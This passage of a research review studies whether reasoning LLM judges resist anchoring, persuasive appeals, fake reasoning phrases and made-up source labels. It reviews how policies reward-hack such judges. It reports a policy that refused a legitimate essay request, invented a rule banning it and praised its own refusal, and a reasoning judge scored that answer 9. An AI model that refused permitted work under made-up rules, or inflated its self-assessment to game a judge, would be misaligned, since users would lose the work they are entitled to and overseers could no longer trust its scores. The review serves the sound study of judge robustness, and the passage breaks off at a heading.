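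Other developers have built similar judges. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge from Meta that learned through reinforcement learning to outline criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was comparing. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles suited to the question, critiques each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test of small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off.

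The table shows how much each change improved accuracy on fixed benchmarks, where a judge has to pick the better of several answers.

| Judge | Change | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 70B | Training the base model to reason as a judge | RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| J1, 70B | Same | RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| J1, 70B | Same | JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning instead of verdict-only training on the same data | Average of three | 77.4 | 81.2 |
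| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Writing principles before the critique | Average of four | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Thinking mode on | RewardBench, average of four categories | 79.1 | 89.7 |

The gain on RM-Bench is the most relevant to surface cues because, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), that benchmark tests whether a judge notices subtle content differences and resists style biases. JudgeBench tests factual correctness on hard problems, and RewardBench is close to saturation. The J1 rows combine the effects of reasoning and extra training. The RM-R1 comparison separates these effects better because both versions used the same data, although the reasoning version also learned from a stronger model's explanations.

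More computation often helps. A 14B judge became more accurate when Chen and colleagues raised its token limit from 512 to 8,192. DeepSeek-GRM rose from 69.9 to 71.0 when it judged each case 32 times and added up the scores, and to 72.8 when another model first removed the half of the judgments that looked least reliable.

But longer reasoning alone is not enough. DeepSeek-R1, a model known for long chains of reasoning, did worse on a sample of 300 RewardBench cases than a 236B model that had completed only the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training. Of the two 7B versions of RM-R1 listed in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), the one built on a model already trained for long reasoning averaged 67.2 on five benchmarks, while the other averaged 70.1. The quality of the principles a model judges by also matters. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on difficult chat questions barely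 changed (76.1 to 75.9). It rose to 77.8 when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts.

The advantage over judges that output only a number is also less certain than the early results suggested. *Skill-RM* (2026), a 27B judge that organizes different kinds of evaluation criteria into a reusable set of instructions, averaged 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The best number-only model in the comparison, with 8B parameters, scored 85.6, and the 32B RM-R1 scored 70.4.

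Accuracy and resistance to cues are different, but there is some evidence for both. Jayarao and colleagues found that after they introduced a bias, verdicts stayed the same in about 91% of cases with thinking on, compared with 85% with thinking off. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less susceptible to bias than models that don't reason. But it found that accurate judges were not always robust, and that judges fine-tuned for evaluation tended to be more sensitive to bias than general-purpose models. The last finding is a concern for reasoning reward models because developers make them by fine-tuning.

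J1 shows that a bias can persist despite training against it. The order in which a judge reads two answers carries no information about their quality, and Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on both orders of every pair. Swapping the order still changed about 21% of the 70B model's verdicts on JudgeBench. Adding a reward for being right in both orders reduced such reversals in the 8B model from 37% to 29% on another benchmark.

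These benchmarks leave a larger gap in the case for protection because their answers are fixed, while a policy in training keeps adapting its answers to the judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies with reasoning judges and with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, but the direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the worse policies. Liu and colleagues found the opposite in the study that used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, where only reasoning judges produced policies that kept scoring well with that judge.

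In both studies, the kind of training judge that did better also more closely resembled the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that gave verdicts without reasoning. Liu and colleagues used a reasoning model as theirs, and their reasoning judges had learned to imitate its reasoning. Biases that the training judge shares with the reference judge could therefore account for part of both results.

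### The ordinary-error view

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a policy can gain reward without improving. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something important, so that even a judge that applies it correctly rewards a worse answer.

They sort the judge's mistakes into three groups. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to warn that a drug can damage the liver and to give the maximum daily dose. A judge might accept an answer that gives only the dose. It might accept one that tells readers to watch for yellow skin, inferring a liver warning that the answer never states. Or it might accept a general discussion of side effects because the topic is right. One would expect a generous or hurried examiner to make these mistakes even without a number or verdict to influence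 the judgment.

Better reasoning helps less when the rubric is incomplete. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied put most of their weight on content that should be present. A policy can raise its score by adding facts, disclaimers and formatting, and it loses little if some of those facts are false. In one of their medical experiments, even a judge that checked every criterion perfectly would have favored the trained policy's answers over the original model's. Frontier models also preferred the trained policy's answers when they judged with the rubric, but they preferred the original model's answers when they judged without it.

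A judge may also mistake part of an answer for an instruction. One policy in the study by Liu and colleagues learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. Another added made-up requirements that its answer happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. A judge that does this is applying the wrong standard, which differs from being pulled toward a number. Liu and colleagues describe these tactics as prompt injection and inflated self-assessment, and don't call them anchoring. But the self-praise could also anchor a judge, and its own effect is unclear because it appeared together with the other tactics.

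One argument against psychological terms is that they may add nothing to a simpler description. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which language models reproduced human biases and cautions that similar behavior is not evidence of the same underlying process. If "the judge missed the error" predicts the same results as "the answer anchored the judge," the simpler description is enough. Mahmoud and colleagues neither make this argument nor test anchoring. They show that other causes can inflate scores, but not whether anchoring also contributes.

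### What each view predicts

The researchers did not state most of these predictions. They follow from taking each view at its strongest.

| | Anchoring | Protection | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Helps little if it starts after the judge has read the answer, and may produce more arguments in the answer's favor | Brings scores closer to real quality, provided the criteria are good | Catches more mistakes, but not problems the rubric leaves out |
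| Stronger judges | Still accept many of the same wrong answers | Accept far fewer wrong answers, even from a policy trained to please them | Apply the rubric more accurately, but still reward answers that exploit its gaps |
| Removing the cue | Deleting a number or self-praise lowers the score somewhat, but the rest of the answer still biases the judge | Hardly changes the score, because the judge gave the cue little weight | Lowers the score if the judge took the text as evidence or an instruction, and otherwise does little |
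| Judges from other families | Fall for the same answers if they also read the answer first | Reject most of these answers if they reason well | Make similar mistakes with the same rubric, but may notice the problem without it |

Some of the most common findings fit all three views. One is that a stronger judge accepts fewer wrong answers but still accepts some. Another is that a wrong answer fools judges from several families, unless those judges reason well enough that, according to the protection view, they should catch it. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful for distinguishing between the views.

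### Where experiments can separate them

The most direct disagreement is over whether a planted cue moves a judge that reasons. Researchers can test this by measuring how far a cue shifts the same model's scores with reasoning on and off. If reasoning protects the judge, the shift should shrink toward zero when reasoning is on. If anchoring survives reasoning, much of the shift should remain, even when the cue is a random number that carries no information about the answer. On the ordinary-error view, a random number should have little effect, but a false claim that the answer has passed a check could have a large one, because the judge might treat it as evidence.

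Even if a judge is susceptible to a cue, training may not teach the policy to use it, because other ways of raising the score may work better. If listing more facts earns three extra points on a rubric and self-praise earns a tenth of a point, the policy will mostly learn to list facts. The strongest form of the anchoring view therefore needs evidence from policies that developed such cues without the experimenter's help. If the ordinary-error view is right, we should expect padding, plausible mistakes and fake instructions instead.

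The hardest disagreement to settle is whether anchoring causes score inflation when it occurs. Commit-first judging greatly reduced errors in Zhou's experiments, as the anchoring view predicts. But a judge that has written its own solution can also compare the answer with it, so it might catch more mistakes in the answer even if the answer had never biased it. Supporters of the protection view could claim the result too, since RM-R1 already solves mathematics problems itself before it evaluates the answers. A fairer test would have the judge write an equally long solution in both conditions, before reading the answer in one and after reading it in the other. If the judge still makes far fewer errors when it writes the solution first, anchoring becomes a much better explanation.

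## Whether planted cues move a judge that reasons

Many experiments on judge bias plant their cues in a score that an earlier judge left in the record, or in a label that names the answer's author. A policy can't change either one, because it writes only the answer. These experiments show whether irrelevant information can move a judge at all, but an experiment has to put the cues inside the answer to show what a policy could gain by writing them.

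Few of the experiments compare one model with reasoning on and off, as the previous section described. More often, researchers told a model to think step by step, or compared models that reason before they answer with models that don't. A model that never learned to reason at length may write only a few sentences of analysis when told to think step by step, and two models can differ in many ways besides whether they reason.

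### An earlier score in the record

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Ante Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated a common workflow. A judge scores an answer out of 5, answers below 4 go back for revision, and a judge then scores the new version, often with the earlier score still in the prompt.

The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored every text in three conditions. In the first, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and randomness setting, for a total of 192,000, of which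 185,271 returned a usable score.

The table compares the third condition with the first. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of answers that scored 4 or more.

| Judge | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
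| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it answers, but the random score still lowered its grades by about a quarter of a point, less than for GPT-4.1 and about as much as for a small Qwen model that doesn't reason by default. Size didn't predict the effect either, since the 3B Llama model's grades shifted far more than those of the 8B or 70B versions. The average shift was only −0.047 for code reviews, but between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three kinds of text.

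The judges had no information showing that the prior score was random. An examiner who hears that a colleague gave an essay 2 out of 5 might reasonably look harder for faults, whereas the German lawyers who threw dice had no such reason to be influenced by the number. The experiment therefore shows that these judges don't score independently of an earlier score, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow a number they had been told was meaningless.

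The value of the prior score sometimes seems to have had little to do with the shift in GPT-4.1's scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible score for a creative-writing text on which the effect was strong. Without metadata, it gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" 7%. With the metadata, "4" rose to nearly 100%. It made almost no difference whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, although an anchor should pull harder toward 1.0. The judge may simply have reacted to being told that the text had already failed once. Just saying that the text was a revision had lowered its average score from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full metadata lowered it to 4.36. Llama 3.2 3B partly repeated this pattern, while the two larger Llama models' scores barely changed.

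They then tested two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one of the summaries. They instructed the judge to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring in one test, and to disregard prior scores and other metadata in the other. The last column shows how much the judge's score rose for each additional point in the prior score.

| Added instruction | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Rise per point of prior score |
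|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step analysis made the shift about 48% larger, but mainly because it raised the judge's score when there was no metadata. The score with metadata hardly changed. The last column is better evidence that reasoning made the judge's score depend more on the prior score. At those rates, raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 would add about 0.8 points to the judge's score without step-by-step analysis and 1.5 points with it. The warning removed this dependence but not the overall drop. These results come from one text and one model, so they show that step-by-step analysis can backfire, but not how often it does.

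The results were different on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had gotten 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it was given no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it was given the classifier's wrong one. Step-by-step analysis raised these rates to 36.9% and 22.5%, but the wrong label still lowered the correction rate by about 14 percentage points.

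For the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label of their own, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.6%, a drop too similar to the first to count as an improvement. The warning worked better. Accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label, although 7 of 163 correct verdicts still switched to it. A warning may work better when the judge picks a category than when it picks a number, but a single test of each isn't enough to establish that.

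The prior scores were also all below 4, while the texts would typically earn between 3 and 5, so the metadata mostly pushed scores down. A policy is optimized to raise its scores, and this experiment doesn't show that "Prior score: 4.9" would do so. Owusu and Feldman (2026) offer some indirect evidence that it might. When they gave Llama and Qwen models irrelevant numbers before quantitative questions, high anchors moved the answers more than low ones did. But estimating a quantity is a different task from grading, and a grade can't exceed the scale's maximum.

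### Labels for an answer's author and date

Labels can raise an answer's score as well as lower it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick one text from each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. It added made-up statements after each pair about where the texts came from, then swapped the statements and asked again.

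GPT-4o picked the first of two answers 72% of the time when it was labeled "2025" and the second "1950," but 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. An "expert" label on the first answer raised GPT-4o's preference for it by 18 points when the second was labeled "unknown source." Gemini chose the first of two stories 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were reversed.

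Some of this effect could be sensible, because an explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 may well be out of date, which is a reason to prefer the newer one if the judge treats the date labels as accurate. This argument is much weaker for stories, but the date labels still moved GPT-4o by 16 points there.

Neither judge mentioned the labels in any of its explanations. Both credited the winning text with qualities such as clarity or completeness. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so these explanations show how a judge justifies a verdict it has already given. A reasoning reward model reasons before it gives a verdict, so the finding may not apply to it.

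*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with six judges and more kinds of labels. Most of the judges again left the dates out of their explanations, but when comparing answers to questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. The dates still shifted these two judges' choices by 37 and 32 points respectively, so noticing a cue didn't stop them from using it. On stories, the same two judges almost never mentioned the dates, and their choices shifted nearly as much. The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on stories.

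The researchers wrote these labels, but a policy could write similar things into an answer, such as "Updated for 2025" or "Reviewed by a specialist." A judge might trust a statement from the scoring system more than one from the policy, so the effects may not be the same size when the policy writes the cue.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Riya Tapwal, Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple tested whether a more structured procedure makes judges less sensitive to labels. In most of their tests, a language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared them in three ways:

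- A direct judge gave a verdict with a short explanation.
- A criteria judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- A locked-evidence judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them. It couldn't change the notes afterward, and had to base its scores on them alone.

Without labels, the direct judges almost never called a tie. The criteria judges called one in roughly 71–84% of cases and the locked-evidence judges in 82–94%, so structure helped the judges recognize equally good summaries as ties.

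Labels weakened the criteria judges' advantage. When a summary carried a credible but meaningless badge, the share of the change in verdicts that went in the badge's direction was between 68% and 100% for the criteria judges, as high as for several direct judges. Under locked evidence, the share was at most about 63%, and near zero for some models. When the researchers swapped the labels identifying each summary as the work of a language model or an older program, some criteria judges followed the misleading labels, while the direct judges did not.

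That last result is hard to interpret. All of the direct judges' movement was toward the label when the labels were correct, but almost none was when they were reversed. Judges that were following the labels should have moved toward them in both cases. Perhaps the presence of any labels made the judges favor one position. The measure is also a share of the movement, so it can reach 100% even when very few verdicts change.

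A simpler test gave clearer results. Judges gave a verdict with the wrong labels, then saw the right ones and decided again. Direct judges changed their verdict 76–85% of the time and criteria judges 76–82%. Locked-evidence judges changed theirs only 5–22% of the time, presumably because their notes on the summaries had not changed.

### Persuasion inside the answer

Tapwal and colleagues also planted cues in the summaries themselves. They padded one summary of a pair with redundant sentences, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone, without changing its factual content. A policy could make either change. The table shows how many percentage points verdicts moved toward the altered summary across the five judges.

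| Judging procedure | Padding | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 | 4–11 |
| Criteria | 9–14 | 8–14 |
| Locked evidence | 0–2 | 0–2 |

Here the criteria judges did worse than the direct ones. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency gave the judges more chances to reward an assertive tone. They describe the criteria judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but the prompt they print asks for a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation. If the judges followed that format, the experiment tests the effect of listing criteria in the prompt more than the effect of reasoning through them.

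Locked evidence almost eliminated the effect in this test. Some of the reduction may come from judges declaring more ties, since a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few verdicts that a cue could change. Frequent ties would be fine when the answers are equally good, but less useful when a policy needs feedback on small improvements. The results were reported without confidence intervals, and none of the five judges was trained to reason at length.

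Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to mathematics solutions that GPT-4o had written with deliberate mistakes. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The sentences used seven techniques. One appealed to authority ("A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly"). Another appealed to the judge's consistency by claiming that the method matched reasoning it had supported before. The other five cited majority opinion, flattered the judge, asked for pity, appealed to the judge's identity as a logical model, or asked it to reward the writer's effort.

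The table shows four judges' scores before and after the appeal to consistency, on problems from the MATH benchmark and primary-school problems from GSM8K.

| Judge | MATH, before | MATH, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.40 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.57 | 3.63 | 3.61 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.48 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.27 |

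Consistency was the strongest technique. Across these four judges and six benchmarks, it raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations, by an average of 3.55% in those 22. Combining it with the appeal to identity raised Qwen2.5 14B's average on one benchmark by 10.6%, from 3.02 to 3.34.

These shifts are small, typically around a tenth of a point. As in the earlier GRPO example with noisy scores, a policy could still slowly learn to use a cue with an effect that small if nothing else interfered. A bigger problem is that the judges score wrong solutions highly even without persuasive text. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong GSM8K solutions 4.40 out of 5 in that condition. Some of this may be fair partial credit, but it also fits the ordinary-error view.

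Persuasion can also lower a score. The added sentence reduced the score GPT-4o gave in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and claiming that most people agreed with the solution reduced it on all six benchmarks. Training would not reinforce techniques that lower scores, but a policy could still find the ones that raise them. For example, GPT-4o gave higher scores on five of the six benchmarks when the writer asked for their effort to count.

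Hwang and colleagues tried two remedies with Qwen2.5 14B on MATH. An instruction to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some techniques, including consistency, but did little against appeals to identity or effort. Step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the effect of persuasion. The persuasive language often reappeared in the judge's justification, which then supported a higher score. Selective accessibility would predict something like this, but the same would happen if the judge treated the persuasive claims as true.

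### Fake reasoning and models that think

The judges discussed so far were mostly ordinary language models, some of them instructed to reason. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that reason before answering, including DeepSeek-R1, o1 and GPT-5, and seven that don't. Each model chose the better of two answers. Four datasets contained pairs of answers with a recorded preference, and four contained factual questions with a right and a wrong option.

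In the first test, they put a short phrase such as "wait wait" or "Let me think" between the two options. They always put the wrong option second to see whether the phrase drew models toward whatever followed it. A policy could produce nearly the same text by opening its answer with such a phrase, but it would benefit only when the judge read its answer second. The table averages their reported accuracy over the datasets and the three kinds of phrase.

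| Judges | Datasets | Accuracy without a phrase | Accuracy with a phrase | Unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reasoning | Preference | 73.8% | 66.4% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning | Preference | 68.8% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Not reasoning | Factual | 86.0% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Reasoning | Factual | 81.5% | 78.9% | 83.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust than non-reasoning models because they changed their verdicts more often, but the reasoning models also lost slightly less accuracy. Both can be true if some verdicts changed from wrong to right. All the models answered with some randomness, so a few verdicts would have changed even without a planted phrase, and long reasoning may add to this variation. The phrases lowered accuracy in both groups, and the results don't clearly show that reasoning made the problem worse.

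In the second test, the researchers placed actual arguments for the wrong option after both answers. The shortest was a single sentence claiming, for example, that experts preferred that option. A longer version gave several steps of bad reasoning, and a third was written as if reconsidering before settling on the wrong option. Two pairs of judges from the same developers show how much the results varied. The figures are accuracy with the fake argument present, and random guessing would score 50%.

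| Judge | Reasons first | Preference data, one sentence | Chemistry, one sentence | Chemistry, several steps | Chemistry, fake reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39% | 37% | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 39% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5 chat | No | 52% | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 61% | 58% | 63% | 64% |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, so comparing them is a fairly good test of whether reasoning protects a judge. On chemistry, V3 usually followed the bad argument and R1 usually resisted it. R1 is probably better at chemistry problems to begin with, but that may be how reasoning protects a judge, by letting it work out the answer and then reject the argument. On preference data there was no answer to work out, and the one-sentence claim fooled both models equally often. The GPT-5 models don't show the same benefit on chemistry, though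 with 100 questions per dataset, most of the differences between the two GPT-5 models could be chance.

Among all 17 models, the reasoning models also did better on chemistry, averaging 55–59% accuracy against the fake arguments, compared with 39–43% for the others. On the preference data, the one-sentence claim left the reasoning models at 44% accuracy and the others at 49%.

One of R1's reasoning traces shows how a claim in the prompt can influence a judgment. The question was "What's the best restaurant near you?", and both answers explained that an AI model doesn't know. One also offered to search if the user gave a location. R1 first preferred the answer without the offer. When the prompt added that many experts preferred the other one, R1 noted the claim and wrote that it still needed to think the question through. It then found reasons to like the offer of a search and guessed that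 experts probably liked it for the same reason. Its arguments were reasonable, so anyone who hadn't seen the first trace would find the influence hard to spot. But this is only one example, and R1 could easily have preferred either answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt that warned against superficial reasoning and one that asked the judge to reflect on its own thinking. On chemistry questions, both prompts raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points when the options contained one of the short phrases. On preference data, the reflection prompt seemed to lower their accuracy by as much as 8 points, but nearly all of that drop came from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine reasoning models stayed at about 65% on average. So the prompts appear to help when there is a fact to check and, apart from o1-mini's drop, to do little otherwise.

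### Random numbers and the inside of the model

The German researchers told their participants that the cue was random, but no judge in these experiments was told this. Studies of numerical estimation come closer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. According to Jhang, a related benchmark, AnchorBench, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. A model that follows the number only when it comes from the reliable source is using evidence, while one that also follows it when it is random is anchoring in the strict sense.

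Jhang measures the effect as

A = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved in full proportion to it. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 67. A model that estimates 110 after the first and 90 after the second has an index of about 0.25. The index for the reliable source minus the index for random numbers measures how well the model distinguishes the two.

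Jhang mainly tested whether asking for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce several biases, using newer models than the judge experiments did, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the main preregistered stage, only one of 45 tests showed an effect above the minimum Jhang had set in advance, and that effect was an increase in error on a question about known outcomes. In later experiments on probability problems, extra output helped when it broke the required calculation into short steps, which brought models close to the correct answer, but asking for more estimates and weights made them less accurate.

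Other estimation studies have mixed results. Jhang reports that *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models acting as sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations, and it affected models much as it affects people. Jhang reports that reasoning models were less susceptible in this study too. But Jhang also cites Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

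Some researchers have used activation patching to look for anchoring inside the network. They run a model on two prompts that differ in the anchor, copy the internal values at one layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports that the earlier finding about shallow layers came from this method. It uses attribution patching instead, a faster approximation that can rank far more of the network's components and connections.

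*Anchors in the Machine* treats the parts of a prompt as players in a game. It measures the anchor's own contribution, called its Banzhaf value, by calculating how much the anchor changes the log-probability of each possible answer, averaged over every combination of the other parts.

The study that traced anchoring to shallow layers also found that reasoning models were less susceptible to it. An anchor could affect how a model first represents a question, but a later calculation could still lead the model to the right answer.

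Owusu and Feldman's experiments may explain when reasoning helps a judge resist an anchor. Models that were more confident in their own answers moved less toward the anchor, whether or not those answers were right. If this explanation is correct, reasoning should help when it leads to a firm answer and do little when the judge remains unsure. It would also make a judge harder to move from a firm answer that is wrong.

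### When reasoning helped

The chemistry results fit this explanation. So does Jayarao and colleagues' test from the previous section, in which thinking mode made small Qwen3 models somewhat harder to bias. That test is the closest of these experiments to a clean comparison. The metadata experiment fits less well. Prior scores shifted grades for factual answers by 0.34 points on average, slightly more than for creative writing, although a judge should be more certain when grading factual answers.

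Reasoning reduced the effect of cues least when the better answer was a matter of preference. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step also gave poor results. It strengthened the cue's effect for GPT-4.1 on the summary and for Qwen2.5 14B on mathematics, and it made no clear difference to the damage from made-up labels in the compliance data. The mathematics result conflicts with a simple rule that reasoning protects a judge whenever the answer can be checked, although a model can justify a solution without solving the problem.

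The order of the steps may therefore matter more than the amount of reasoning. Locked evidence, which required judges to write down what the summaries contained before giving a score, reduced the influence of every cue in that study. Those judges still saw the label or the assertive wording before they took notes, which could have biased the notes but mostly didn't.

These results don't include a judge like RM-R1 or J1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about other models' answers. That training could make a judge better at checking claims, or better at arguing for whatever verdict it already favors. If the preference results carry over, reasoning gives the least protection on essays and advice, where developers most need a reward model.

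## Whether policies learn such cues in training

Policies learn to praise their own answers when they are rewarded with a judge's scores. In the most detailed experiment with reasoning judges, the policy combined self-praise with other tricks, so the effect of the praise alone is unclear. Other training runs come closer to isolating self-praise, but their write-ups don't specify whether the judges reasoned before scoring.

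### Three policies and their training judges

Liu and colleagues trained three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) using judges they had trained to agree with gpt-oss-120b. These judges had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned before scoring, and others gave only a grade. The policies trained on about 117,000 user requests for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b served as the reference judge and scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

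Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum of 9 points from its own training judge, but the reference score depended on the kind of judge. When the judge didn't reason, the reference score peaked and then dropped, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. A larger judge delayed the drop, but neither that nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

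The table shows that a judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect, was a poor guide to what happened in training. More accurate grading therefore does not seem to fully explain the reasoning judges' results.

| Training judge | Agreement | Result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, using rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
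| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, first imitated gpt-oss-120b's long reasoning | 85.9 | Reference score kept rising |
| 8B, first imitated its long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Reference score kept rising |
| 8B, first imitated its medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Weaker on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, first imitated its short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Worse reward hacking than with medium reasoning |

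The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than any other judge tested, but policies trained against it still learned to exploit it. Policies trained against the 4B reasoning judge improved their reference scores, even though that judge agreed less with gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning alone wasn't enough either, since the 8B judge that wasn't trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did no better in policy training than judges that gave only a grade.

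Among the judges that imitated that reasoning, more reasoning led to higher reference scores. This may not support the protection view, because the reference judge ran at its highest reasoning setting, so the judges that had imitated long reasoning were also the most likely to share its biases.

### What the Llama policy had learned

The policies' answers show that the rising reference scores did not mean better work. One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. After 1,100 steps with the 4B reasoning judge, the Llama policy refused to write it. Its answer had five parts:

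1. A refusal, with the claim that the platform's rules forbade the request.
2. A marker suggesting that the answer had ended.
3. A short verdict that the refusal was correct, gave a clear reason and offered alternatives.
4. The text of a made-up rule that banned exactly what this user had asked for.
5. Repeated statements that the request broke the rule and that the refusal was right.

Liu and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

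The judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the refusal a 9. Its written reasoning started from the premise that a rule prohibited the essay, then concluded that the answer had refused correctly, given a clear reason and offered alternatives. This conclusion repeats the policy's own verdict almost word for word. Liu and colleagues had placed the answer between markers in the judge's prompt, to show which text came from the policy, and had instructed the judge to give very low scores to answers crafted to win high ones. They had added these safeguards after seeing similar tricks in early tests, but the judge still noted that there was no adversarial content. Several further changes to the prompt did not help.

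Two of the three views can explain this judgment. On the anchoring view, the policy's verdict pulled the judge's verdict toward it, and the judge's reasoning mostly restated what it had read. On the ordinary-error view, the judge accepted a false premise and then reasoned sensibly, because a polite refusal would deserve a good score if the platform really banned essays. One could test which view is right by having the judge score the response once with only the praise removed and once with only the invented rule removed. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

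The result is harder to reconcile with the view that reasoning protects judges. Both the training judge and the reference judge reasoned before they scored, and to reject the answer they only had to notice that the supposed rule appeared only in the answer itself.

### The same tricks on a public benchmark

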